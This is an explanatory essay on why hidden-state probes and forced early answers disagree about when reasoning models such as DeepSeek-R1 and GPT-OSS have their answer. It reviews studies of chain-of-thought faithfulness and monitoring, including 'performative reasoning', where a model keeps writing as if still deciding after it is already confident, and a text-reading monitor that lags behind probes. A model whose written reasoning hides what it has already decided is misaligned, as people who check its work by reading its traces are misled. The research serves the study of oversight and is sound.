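# Why hidden-state probes and forced early answers disagree about when a reasoning model has its answer

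## What a probe reads and what a forced answer asks

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. This working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, can run to thousands of words, and the model has often arrived at its answer some way before the end. Researchers want to locate that point partly because somebody pays for the computation used to generate the words after it. People who read traces to check on a model also want to know whether the text led to the answer or whether the model kept writing after it already had one.

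Two common methods test whether a reasoning model has its answer before it finishes its reasoning trace. One trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the answer from the model's hidden states partway through the trace. The other cuts the trace short and makes the model answer immediately. The two methods often disagree on the same unfinished trace.

Suppose a reasoning model is asked what a customer pays for an £80 coat after a shop cuts the price by 25% and then takes another £10 off at the till. The options are A (£40), B (£50), C (£60) and D (£70). The model begins its trace by working out that a quarter of 80 is 20, so the reduced price is 60. A researcher stops it there. The text so far is the prefix, and the place where it stops is the cut point. A probe run on the prefix outputs B. The researcher then adds the words "The answer is", called the forcing suffix, and lets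 the model write the next word. It writes C, which is the forced answer.

If nobody had interfered, the model would have taken off the £10 and finished on B. The final answer is whatever the model gives when the trace runs to completion, right or wrong, so here it is B. If the model had forgotten the till discount and ended on C, the final answer would have been C and the probe's prediction would have been wrong. Models choose each word by a weighted random draw, so one prefix can lead to several endings. A free continuation is a fresh completion drawn from the prefix with nothing added.

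A model can "have an answer" in two senses. An answer is ready at a cut point if some stated method can already recover the final answer from the prefix. In the coat trace, the probe recovers B at a cut point where forcing does not, so B is ready only by the probe. Commitment is stronger: the model has settled on an answer, and further reasoning will not change it. No single reading can establish commitment, because it depends partly on what happens later.

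### Hidden states and probes

As a language model processes text, it computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token (a word or a piece of one) at each of its layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, each hidden state holds 4,096 numbers. Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, read hidden states at 33 layers, so a trace of 300 tokens leaves about 40 million numbers to search. Outsiders can see hidden states only in open models, whose weights are public, because closed models return little besides text.

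To build a probe for the final answer, a researcher runs the model on a few thousand questions, saves the hidden states along each trace, and labels every trace with the answer it ended on. Only the probe is trained, and the model's weights stay fixed. The answer counts as decodable if the probe can predict it on questions absent from the training set. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, on four-option exam questions from the benchmark MMLU-Redux. They trained the probe on trace prefixes of random length so that it would work at any cut point, and tested it on 528 held-out questions.

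The simplest probe is linear and looks at one token. It multiplies that token's hidden state by a matrix to get four scores, one per option, and turns the scores into probabilities. On DeepSeek-R1 it failed: averaged over all positions in the trace it was right 31.85% of the time, where chance was about 28%. An attention probe on the same data reached 87.98%. (Both figures are for the layer with the best test accuracy, which flatters them a little.)

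An attention probe learns which tokens to look at. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, give the form that Boppana and colleagues borrowed. With hidden states h₁ to hₙ for the tokens of the prefix, the probe learns a vector q that sets the weights and, for each option k, a vector vₖ that does the reading:

weight of token t: wₜ = exp(hₜ·q) / Σᵤ exp(hᵤ·q)

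score of option k: Σₜ wₜ (hₜ·vₖ)

EleutherAI's *attention probes* add several such heads and a learned adjustment for position. The coat trace suggests why pooling helps. The last hidden state belongs to the token "60" and may hold little else. Anything the model has computed about the £10 could be stored at earlier tokens, at a different distance back in every trace. The linear probe reads only the last token before the cut, while the attention probe can give more weight to the useful tokens wherever they are. It can also use the tokens of the question, and in DeepSeek-R1 the better probes beat chance before the trace began. A correct reading at an early cut point may therefore not depend on the reasoning.

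### Which answer, whether it is right, and how far along

Probes on reasoning traces have at least three different targets, and success with one is poor evidence of success with another. The probe of Boppana and colleagues predicts which answer the model will give. It outputs a letter, which is scored on whether it matches the model's final answer, regardless of whether that answer is correct.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained a probe to predict correctness instead. They divided traces into chunks that each contain an intermediate answer, had a second model mark each answer right or wrong, and trained a small network on the hidden state of the chunk's last token. They reweighted the training loss because most intermediate answers from a strong model are right. On questions like those in training, the probe's confidence closely matched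 the share of answers that were right, with a calibration error mostly around 0.1 or less. One token is enough here, presumably because the probe always reads at the end of a stretch of reasoning that reaches an answer. The probe outputs a number such as 0.9, not an answer letter. On the coat trace, it should give "60" a low score, and it could do so even if the hidden states didn't contain "50".

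Correctness is partly predictable before the model writes anything. Afzal and colleagues trained a probe on hidden states at the end of the prompt to predict whether the chain of thought would succeed. Its accuracy was 60% to 76.4% on sets where guessing gives 50%. They also trained BERT, a text classifier, on the text of the prompts alone. Its accuracy came within 1.6 to 7.3 points of the probe's on each of their six combinations of model and dataset, so most of the signal was available from the wording of the question.

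Probes can also be trained to predict the stage of the reasoning. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, trained linear probes to predict which tenth of the trace a token falls in. Their best accuracy was 35.9%, on the small open model Qwen3-4B, compared with 10% for guessing. It fell to 21.2% on traces longer than any in training. They warn that the labels are token position divided by trace length, so the probe may be tracking position and expected length more than actual progress in the reasoning. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) checks for this problem by comparing its probes with a classifier that receives only the position. The probes predict the type of operation under way, such as extracting facts or stating the answer. Position alone predicted some operations well, but the hidden states did better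 on all of them, in three models.

Stage can confound probes for the other two targets. Answers get easier to recover as a trace goes on, so a probe that mostly detects nearness to the end will seem to detect readiness fairly well.

### Decodable and used

A probe is a separate model that researchers train after the original model is finished. Belinkov (2021) reviews the method in *Probing Classifiers* and considers this separation its main limitation. A good score shows that the hidden states correlate with some property, but not whether the model uses that property. He describes an experiment on models trained on data in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the models had no reason to learn it. Probes could still predict the property from the hidden states.

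A probe may also score well because it has learned the task itself, rather than because the hidden states contain the information. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which a probe can only memorise, and comparing accuracy on these tags with accuracy on real parts of speech. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. The linear probe's selectivity was much higher (26.0 against 4.5), so its accuracy on the real task reflects much more of what was in the hidden states.

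As a control, Boppana and colleagues trained the same attention probe on random answer labels, and it got 28.24%, about chance. This rules out memorisation, but the probe could still be reading something correlated with the answer, such as the type of question, because shuffling the labels breaks that link as well as the link to the model's own conclusion. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a finer control, shuffling labels only among states at the same position in the chain, so that position remains informative but nothing else does. Its probes still beat these controls in all 50 cases it reports for its main layers.

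None of these controls tests whether the model uses the answer a probe decodes. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) points out that an answer may be decodable from a prefix while the model's own output at that moment favors a different one. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) add in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that a probe can give a strong reading for an option merely because the model is about to mention it.

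### How to force an answer

Forcing needs no training. The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Run the model to completion and record the trace and the final answer.
2. Cut the trace, at a sentence or paragraph break or after a fixed share of the tokens.
3. Add the suffix. Reasoning models write their trace inside a marked block, and the suffix may close that block first or leave it open.
4. Read the probabilities of the next token, or let the model write a short answer and take that.

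Forced-answer prompts vary in their details. For DeepSeek-R1, Boppana and colleagues closed the reasoning block and opened a line of structured output with an empty "answer" field, so that the next token should be a letter. They chose this wording because it most often produced a letter straight away. They then rescaled the probabilities of A to D to sum to one. The rescaled figures could look just as confident even if the letters together had only 2% of the original probability because the model was much more likely to write something else.

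Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, left the block open, added a sentence beginning "Therefore, the final answer is", and took the model's most likely completion. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a shorter label, "Final Answer:", in the same way. *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex* (2024) uses a suffix that imitates the model's own voice, "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem." That paper calls its method "Probe-In-The-Middle", which can mislead readers because the "probe" is a prompt, not a classifier.

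Forcing early answers began as a way to test faithfulness, meaning whether a written explanation reflects how the model got its answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) took chains of thought, typically three to six sentences long, and cut them short after every sentence. At each cut they asked a 175-billion-parameter model for the "single, most likely answer" and read the next-token probabilities of the options. If the answer had stopped changing, they called the remaining reasoning post-hoc, meaning that the model produced it after the conclusion was certain. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. *LIFT* (Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea but measures how far the log-probability of the answer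 drops when a step and everything after it are removed.

In the 2023 experiment, Lanham and colleagues put the same closing question after both complete and truncated chains, so every answer they compared followed the same suffix. A present-day reasoning model ends its own trace and gives its final answer without a suffix. Only the forced answer has one, so the two answers differ in the suffix as well as in how much reasoning precedes them.

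### Why two perfect instruments can disagree

Write c for the prefix, including the question, and s for the suffix. Forced answering reads

P(a | c, s),

the probability that the model gives answer a immediately after the prefix and the suffix. For a one-letter answer and a model that exposes its next-token probabilities, this is an exact figure.

The model also has a distribution for what happens when nobody interrupts: the probability that a free continuation from c ends in answer a. Call it P_free(a | c). Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, followed it token by token in the closed model GPT-3.5 and found that one token can sometimes send the text to a different outcome. Wang and Zhu set P_free against the forced distribution in much this notation, and estimate it by sampling eight continuations from each prefix. The estimate is unbiased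 but coarse. They put the chance of landing within 0.25 of the true value at 91% or more, though the inequality they cite guarantees only about 26% for eight samples. (The real figure depends on the true value; at one half it is 93%.)

A probe aims at P_free, by way of its training. Under log loss, the standard choice, the penalty on each training example is −log q(A | h), where h stands for the hidden states the probe receives, A for the answer the trace went on to give, and q for the probability the probe assigned to it. For a given h the average penalty is

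−Σₐ P(a | h) log q(a | h) = entropy of P(· | h) + KL divergence of q from P(· | h).

The probe doesn't affect the entropy. The divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions, is zero only when q equals P(a | h), so the best possible probe outputs the probability of the final answer given the hidden states. The prefix determines the hidden states, so P(a | h) is an average of P_free(a | c) over all the prefixes that are indistinguishable to the probe, each weighted by how often it appears in training. In practice, many prefixes are indistinguishable because the probe reads one layer and reduces it to a few scores.

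In the coat example, suppose that 90% of free continuations from the prefix end on B, and 10% leave out the till discount and end on C. Suppose also that the probe cannot distinguish this prefix from an equally common one, on another question, whose continuations split evenly between B and C. Its best output for either prefix is then the average of the two. Meanwhile, the suffix forces an answer just after the model has written "60".

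| Coat prefix | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free continuation | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Best possible probe | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Forced answer | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

The probe's top answer is B and the forced answer is C, but neither method has made an error. More training data would not make them agree, because even a probe that could distinguish every prefix would output 0.90 for B, which is even further from the forced figure of 0.35.

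The averaging can also make the probe predict the less likely answer for a prefix. Suppose the other prefix is three times as common as the coat prefix, and 80% of its continuations end on C. The best probe then gives B a probability of (0.90 + 3 × 0.20) / 4, or 0.375, and C a probability of 0.625. It therefore outputs C for the coat prefix, even though 90% of that prefix's continuations end on B.

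The forced probability differs from P_free for a different reason. The suffix changes the text the model is continuing. Wang and Zhu prove that the gap between the free and forced probabilities of the correct answer is at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference in probability they give to any set of outcomes. In the table, the gap and the distance are both 0.55. A measured gap is therefore a lower bound on the distance, so a gap of 0.55 means that the suffix has moved at least that much probability. Wang and Zhu find gaps of about this size early in real traces.

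The probe estimates the outcome of free continuation because its labels come from free continuation. If the same probe were trained on forced answers, it would estimate the forced distribution, averaged in the same way. The choice of labels matters little near the end of a trace, where the model would naturally write an answer next, but it matters a good deal in the middle. Papers on early stopping do not always make this distinction. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025), for instance, lists a hidden-state probe for correctness and the model's confidence in a forced answer as alternative signals for when to stop, although they differ in target as well as method.

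### The four outcomes

Every cut point falls into one of four groups, depending on whether only the probe, only the forced answer, both, or neither matches the final answer. Boppana and colleagues use this division when they plot agreement on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI.

When the probe and the forced answer are both correct, the answer is ready by either standard. The model may have finished its reasoning, or it may have been able to answer from memory before it started. It may still not be committed to the answer, since a later step could change it and another could change it back.

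In the coat trace, only the probe is right. The suffix forced an answer between two steps, so the model gave the result of the first. But the same pattern would appear if the probe had picked up a correlate of the answer that plays no part in the model's reasoning, or had been right by chance, as a random guess among four options would be a quarter of the time. Distinguishing these explanations requires another experiment, such as sampling free continuations or altering the hidden states to see whether the answer changes.

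If only the forced answer is right, the first thing to suspect is a fault in the probe, which may use a poor layer, have too little training data, or face questions unlike those it was trained on. Forcing also gives the model more computation. The model runs all its layers on the prefix and processes the suffix before it answers, so it may finish a short calculation whose result was not yet in the hidden states at the cut point. Chance in how the trace ends can also produce this outcome. In the table, one coat trace in ten ends on C, and on those traces the forced answer is right and the probe is wrong, from exactly the same prefix.

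When the probe and the forced answer are both wrong, the most natural interpretation is that the model has not worked out its answer yet. If they give the same wrong letter, the model may well have been leaning towards it and changed course later, which is a finding about the trace, whereas two different wrong letters are closer to noise.

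## DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS and a forecasting model measured both ways

Boppana and colleagues used both probes and forced answers on six open models. The two largest were DeepSeek-R1 and the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. The other four were R1's "distills", Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained on text written by R1. The researchers were mainly interested in what they call performative reasoning, where a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as though it were still working it out, rather than in comparing the two methods.

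To detect this, they also needed to know what a reader could tell from the text alone, so they used another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a monitor. It read each prefix and named the option the trace seemed to be heading for, or returned "N/A". They instructed it not to solve the question itself, to treat a run through the options as neutral, and to return N/A rather than guess early. These instructions keep Gemini's own knowledge out of the result, but they also make it slower to name an answer, which explains part of its lag behind the other two methods.

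The questions came from two benchmarks. MMLU-Redux supplied 5,280 questions in 57 subjects, many of which mainly test recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which more often take several steps of reasoning. The distilled models answered only the MMLU-Redux questions, because GPQA-Diamond was too hard for the smaller ones to give a usable spread of answers.

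### Easy questions and hard ones

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer both matched R1's final answer with high accuracy from the start of the trace, while the monitor was much less accurate at first but caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved at similar rates.

Two of R1's MMLU-Redux traces illustrate the difference. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. The probe gave option B over 90% from the beginning and hardly moved. The other question asked for the output of a line of Python 3. The probe first favoured B, the right answer for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 discussed the options. At step 38 R1 turned to a difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe moved to C. Stopping at 90% and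 taking B would have been wrong. A well-calibrated 90% should be wrong one time in ten, so this isn't a fault in the probe, but it does mean that the model can still change its answer after a confident reading.

Boppana and colleagues quantified the contrast between the benchmarks by comparing how fast each method improved. They fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the trace, took the slope in each twentieth of the trace, and averaged the difference from the monitor's slope.

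| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Suppose a probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 100% over a trace while the monitor's rises from 20% to 100%. The slopes are 0.2 and 0.8, a difference of 0.6. If the probe stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout, the slopes would be equal and the measure would be zero, even though the answer was readable well before the text revealed it. So the 0.012 for R1 on GPQA-Diamond means that the two curves are nearly parallel, but the probe and the forced answer were still somewhat ahead of the monitor there.

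The probe and the forced answer rank the two benchmarks in the same order for both models, so the main finding holds with either method. The size of the effect is less certain, because with the probe, the measure is about 35 times as large on MMLU-Redux as on GPQA-Diamond for R1, but not quite twice as large for GPT-OSS.

Boppana and colleagues also had Gemini mark the steps where a trace backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation. In the 215 R1 traces where the probe started at 90% or more and never dropped below it, these made up 2.0% of all steps, against 4.5% in the other traces. For GPT-OSS the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%. Such steps were therefore less common when the probe stayed high, which is a weaker result than the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts. Within a trace, the timing of these steps had no stable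 relation to that of shifts in the probe, and the result changed with the window size and the threshold for a shift.

### What the 87.98% covers

The evidence that the attention probe can identify R1's answer very early is the plot of its accuracy by position, which starts high on MMLU-Redux. Boppana and colleagues infer this from the probe's average accuracy over the whole trace, 87.98% against 31.85% for the linear probe. That average isn't enough by itself, because it includes the last stretch, where the answer is easy to recover. An accuracy that climbed steadily from 76% to 100% would also average about 88%.

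The same average was much lower in the distills. The best probes reached 55.38% in the 1.5B model, 64.46% in the 7B, 71.81% in the 14B and 73.41% in the 32B. In the 1.5B model, the probe started near chance and gained most of its accuracy in the second half of the trace. Boppana and colleagues interpret this as a difference in knowledge, where a large model can recall an answer that a small one has to work out. But besides being larger, the full R1 has a different base model and learned to reason by reinforcement learning rather than from another model's text. The jump from 73.41% in the 32B distill to 87.98% in R1 therefore has several causes, which makes the trend harder to extend to large closed models.

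Some of the gap may also come from the probes. When Boppana and colleagues varied the training settings on R1, the best layer's accuracy ranged from about 25.5%, which is chance, to 87.98%. Probes failed altogether at most layers of the 14B model, and the 32B model's probes were also unstable from layer to layer. The researchers suspect unstable training. A probe's score is therefore a lower limit on what the hidden states contain, and any comparison between probing and forcing depends partly on how well the probe was tuned.

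### Where the probe and the forced answer part

The appendix plots compare the two methods at each point of the trace. Here, a method is "ahead" if it matched the final answer more often.

| Model | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B and 7B distills | MMLU-Redux | Probe ahead throughout |
| 14B and 32B distills | MMLU-Redux | About level in the first half, then forced accuracy falls and the probe is ahead |
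| R1 | MMLU-Redux | Forced answer ahead at the start, with the difference shrinking later |
| R1 | GPQA-Diamond | Forced answer slightly ahead |
| GPT-OSS | MMLU-Redux | Probe ahead |
| GPT-OSS | GPQA-Diamond | Forced answer ahead |

R1's result is the least surprising. Many MMLU-Redux questions need only recall, and forcing an answer at the start amounts to asking R1 the question without letting it reason. The forced answer uses the whole model, while the probe uses only one layer and what it learned from a few thousand examples.

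For the small distills, they suggest that forcing fails because it is off-policy, meaning that the model has to continue from text it would not have written itself. At least for R1, the unnatural part was closing the reasoning block in the middle of a calculation, since the original question had already asked for the answer in the same structured format as the suffix. A large model may cope with this better than a small one, which would explain why the gap between forced answers and the probe narrowed as size increased.

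Boppana and colleagues did not test this. A direct test would draw free continuations from the same prefixes and check whether they ended on the probe's answer or the forced one, but they consider resampling too compute-intensive for thorough use on very large models or very long traces. The 1.5B model, where the gap was clearest, would have needed fairly little compute. Some of the gap may also come from how they measured forced answers. They picked the suffixes for R1 and GPT-OSS to draw out a letter immediately, but describe no such choice for the distills. They also dropped any letter that was not among the 20 most likely next tokens, so if most of a distill's probability was on other tokens, the ranking of the remaining letters might mean little. Reporting the total probability on A to D before rescaling would show how much of the gap comes from this.

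The fall in the 14B and 32B models is stranger, because the prefix contains more reasoning in the second half than in the first. The probe's accuracy was rising over the same stretch, so the answer can't have been missing from the hidden states. Boppana and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the forced answer may depend too heavily on the calculation in progress and so give a plausible result instead of the one the model is heading for. This happens in the coat trace, where a cut just after "60" produces C. It could also happen when a trace that has reached its answer goes back to check another option and the cut falls during the check. They did not test this explanation either, though a first step would be to sort the late cut points by what the trace was doing at the time.

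For GPT-OSS on GPQA-Diamond, where the forced answer was ahead, they suggest that the probe transferred poorly. They had trained all their probes on MMLU-Redux and applied them unchanged to GPQA-Diamond, where the probes' average accuracy was 67.77% on R1 and 50.74% on GPT-OSS. Forcing needs no training, so it avoids this problem. The GPT-OSS probe was also overconfident on the new questions, which is consistent with poor transfer.

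They did run one relevant experiment, in which they continued training the probes on 19 GPQA-Diamond questions. Accuracy went from 67.77% to 67.78% on R1 and from 50.74% to 50.95% on GPT-OSS, and they concluded that direct transfer was good enough to use. But they trained at a learning rate of 0.00001. In their own tuning runs on R1, probes trained from scratch at that rate stayed at chance after 20 passes through the whole MMLU-Redux training set. Training on 19 questions at the same rate could hardly have changed the probes, so one would expect near-identical scores whether or not transfer was poor. A proper test would train a fresh probe on several thousand hard questions from elsewhere.

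Poor transfer also raises a doubt about the contrast between easy and hard questions, since a probe that works badly on GPQA-Diamond would start low there even if the model already had its answer. The forced answers mostly remove this doubt because they also started low on GPQA-Diamond, and on R1 both methods were wrong at the start on 40% of the questions.

### An option that looks true

The random-label control, in which the probe scored 28.24%, rules out a fault in the procedure, such as the same questions appearing in both the training and test sets, and a high score that comes only from some letters being more common than others. Boppana and colleagues also conclude from it that the real probe reads information already present in the model instead of working out the answer itself, but the control doesn't show this. Random letters follow no rule, so no probe can predict them on new questions,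 however much computation it does. A probe that took the question's content from the hidden states and solved the question itself would also drop to chance.

One possibility it leaves open is that the probe detects which option looks true. As a model processes a question and its four options, its hidden states may come to mark one option as fitting the question better than the rest. That wouldn't necessarily mean the model had chosen that option, since it might still reason its way to another, as R1 did with the Python question. But if the model is usually right, the option that looks true is usually also the final answer. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a probe that always picked the correct option would match its final answer 90% of the time without detecting anything about the model's choice.

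The probes may be detecting a rough association between a question and one of its options rather than a conclusion. In the paper, the better probes on R1 beat chance before the trace began. In GPT-OSS, probes had some success on MMLU-Redux even in the first few layers, which is early for the model to have reached a conclusion.

Questions the model gets wrong can separate the two, because the correct option and the final answer differ. On these questions, a probe for the final answer should output the model's wrong answer. This test would more easily catch a probe that reads which option is true than one that reads which option the model finds plausible, since a false option can look true to the model. The published accuracies pool right and wrong answers.

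The tests of early exit don't help, because they score the probe against the correct answer. In these tests Boppana and colleagues stopped each trace once the probe reached 95% confidence and took the probe's letter as the answer. Boppana and colleagues give these results:

| Model and questions | Tokens saved | Accuracy, as a share of the full trace's |
|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU-Redux | 67.7% | 96.7% |
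| R1, GPQA-Diamond | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 26.1% | 98.2% |

For saving tokens it makes no difference whether the probe reads a decision or a plausible option, as long as the letter is right. (The 100.8% is no sign that the probe knows better than the model. With 157 test questions, it comes to about one extra correct answer.)

Another explanation, that the probe detects the option the model is about to mention, looks less likely on these questions. Han and colleagues applied the same kind of attention probe to MMLU traces from Qwen3-8B and found a stronger signal for the final answer than for the next option mentioned. They add that even a strong signal is not evidence of when the model committed to its answer.

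### Forecasts with and without reasoning

Forced answering appears to do much better in a study that shares two authors with *Reasoning Theater*. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) forced answers from Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a model tuned to forecast news events. The answers are a few words long instead of a letter. One question is which court will hold the first hearing of a rapper charged with a terror offence. Most prompts include summaries of about five news articles.

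Sarfati and colleagues forced the model to answer before any reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning block after the question and opening the answer field. They collected ten forced answers and ten free ones per question, on 302 test questions and two further sets based on Al Jazeera's news coverage. They conclude that forcing is a "near-exact proxy" for the model's committed answer and its confidence, and uses between a fiftieth and a seventieth of the compute.

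But the forced answer matched the most common free answer on only 67% of the test questions. On the two Al Jazeera sets, the match rates were 64% and 56%, with the lower rate on the set whose prompts contain no articles.

The "near-exact" part comes from a different comparison. Sarfati and colleagues read the probabilities of the forced answers directly from the model in a single pass, then compared them with how often each answer came up when they sampled forced answers. The correlation was 0.982. Both measurements use forced answers, so the result shows that one pass is a good substitute for repeated sampling, but not whether the model would give the same answer after reasoning.

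The confidence result does compare forced with free answers. The model gives a probability with each forecast, and the test questions ranked much the same by average stated confidence with and without reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.90). But a model can assign 60% to one court before reasoning and 60% to another afterwards. Sarfati and colleagues note that stated confidence tracks how hard a question is more than whether reasoning would change the answer.

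Free reasoning was right only 1.9 percentage points more often than forcing on the test set, but it could have changed more answers than that. The model gets most of these questions wrong either way, so reasoning can replace one wrong answer with another without changing accuracy. When the forced answer was wrong, the correct one was usually missing from the forced candidates.

A 67% match has to be judged against how much the free answers vary among themselves. Sarfati and colleagues measured this only for the 8B version of the forecaster. With the randomness of its word choice set low, 66% of its free answers to a question agreed with the most common one, falling to 30% at the highest setting. If the 32B model varies as much, a forced answer predicts its usual free answer about as well as one full run of reasoning does, which makes it fair to call the forced answer a "proxy", though not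 a "near-exact" one. A stricter baseline would be how often the most common answers from two separate batches of free runs agree. That figure is probably higher, and without it we can't tell how many of the mismatches on the remaining third of questions come from reasoning that changed the model's answer and how many come from chance.

So the forecasting result is compatible with the failures of forcing in the R1 distills. It concerns the start of the trace, where R1's forced answers also did well and there is no half-finished calculation to interrupt. The forecaster may also have been trained on text similar to the forcing suffix. The 8B version is derived from Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3 models were trained to answer directly after an empty reasoning block as one of their normal modes. If the 32B model is also derived from Qwen3, forcing it this way is hardly off-policy.

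Sarfati and colleagues also used probes, but the results can't be compared with the study's forced answers because the probes were trained on the 8B forecaster rather than the 32B one, and to predict whether the forecast would turn out correct. Using only hidden states from the prompt, the probes scored a correct forecast higher than an incorrect one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sarfati and colleagues consider this consistent with forecasts being largely fixed before the reasoning starts. However, all ten runs on a question have identical hidden states at that point, so the probes can only identify which questions the model tends to get right. They could do that equally well if the model had no particular answer yet.

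## Forcing an answer compared with letting the model continue

Wang and Zhu compared forced answers with free continuations, which Boppana and colleagues had not done. From each unfinished trace, they sampled eight free continuations and one forced answer, then measured how often each kind was correct. They had no probe because they accessed their models through interfaces that don't expose hidden states.

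Wang and Zhu tested GPT-OSS and two sizes of Qwen3, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, each in thinking and non-thinking mode. In non-thinking mode, the reasoning block stays empty and any working goes into the reply. Their main benchmark was MATH-500, which has 500 maths problems with short answers. They also used GPQA-Diamond and, for Qwen3 only, the 164 programming tasks of HumanEval. They cut each trace at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length. Their forcing suffix ended with `\boxed{`, which opens the LaTeX box where models usually put final answers to maths problems. They stopped the forced answer at the first closing brace or after 64 tokens.

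At the 10% cut, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | MATH-500, free | MATH-500, forced | GPQA-Diamond, free | GPQA-Diamond, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 70 | 25 | 64 | 26 |
| Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | 74 | 21 | 60 | 34 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 75 | 34 | 73 | 34 |
| Qwen3-32B, non-thinking | 76 | 29 | 65 | 40 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92 | 22 | 82 | 19 |

The gap between forced and free accuracy narrows as the trace goes on. For Qwen3-32B in thinking mode on MATH-500, Wang and Zhu report a gap of 54 points at the 10% cut, 29 at 30%, 9 at 50% and 5 at 70%. The table above gives 41 points at the 10% cut, and the paper does not explain the difference. In a run on 50 problems with more closely spaced cuts, forced accuracy rose from 32% after 2% of the trace to 91% halfway through, while free accuracy stayed near 90% throughout.

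HumanEval adds little to the comparison. When allowed to continue freely, the model often wrote a working program even from the first point where its reasoning was cut off, but if the 64-token limit also applied to forced answers on HumanEval, many of those programs would have been too short to run.

### Two wrong answers and the 42%

One MATH-500 problem is to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100. From a cut 10% of the way through the trace, all eight free continuations by Qwen3-32B reached the correct answer, −50, but the forced answer was 50. Wang and Zhu classify this as a dropped sign. The 50 could also be an intermediate value, the number of pairs, since the usual method groups the terms into 50 pairs worth −1 each. However, the forced answer was still 50 at 80% of the trace, when the model had presumably dealt with the sign, so an unfinished calculation is a poor explanation for the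 later cuts.

The other example defines f(x) = 2ˣ and asks for the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))). The successive values are 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, so the answer is 256. All eight free continuations reached 256, but the forced answer was 4. The paper describes 4 as f(1), the result of the first step, but f(1) is 2, and 4 is the result of the second step. It is also the square root of the third result, which the model would give if it applied f three times instead of four.

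At the 10% cut, this model had 208 such failures, where at least six of the eight free continuations were right but the forced answer was wrong. That is 42% of all 500 problems. Free continuation recovered about 70% of the 500, or 350, so forcing failed on 59% of the recoverable problems. The abstract understates this result by giving 42% as the failure rate among recoverable problems.

Wang and Zhu also classify 59% of the failures as outputs of one or two characters, 30% as intermediate values and 11% as errors of sign or parity. They attribute the first group to a reflex to answer immediately. But "50" and "4" are also one or two characters long, so that group could include failures of the other two types. The classification therefore doesn't establish how many forced answers were intermediate values.

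### An ordinary sentence in an unusual place

A forced prompt is out of distribution because of where the suffix appears. The model wrote the prefix itself, and it often writes sentences like the suffix at the end of a trace, but it would almost never write one a tenth of the way through. P(s | c), the probability that the model would write the suffix s after the prefix c, is therefore tiny at an early cut and much higher near the end.

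This affects the answer because the suffix implies that the work is finished. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(a | c, s) = P(s, a | c) / P(s | c),

so the forced distribution covers only continuations in which the writer announces a final answer at the cut. In the coat trace, a writer who does so straight after "60" has probably forgotten the till discount. C is then a good prediction of the next word, even for a model that would have gone on to B if left alone. A forced answer can also be wrong for a simpler reason, that the model has had little practice at such junctions and predicts badly there. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

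Qwen3 had little direct practice at answering from an incomplete thinking block. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes training examples with complete thinking blocks and with empty ones, and notes that the ability to answer from an incomplete block emerged without explicit training. To stop the model early, Qwen's developers insert a sentence saying that it must stop because the user has limited time, and then close the block. That sentence could itself change the model's behaviour, so *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) includes a control that adds only the closing marker. Qwen's *Quickstart* recommends allowing more than 1,024 tokens of thinking before stopping the model this way, but Wang and Zhu's 10% cut comes after about 290 tokens in the average thinking-mode trace on MATH-500.

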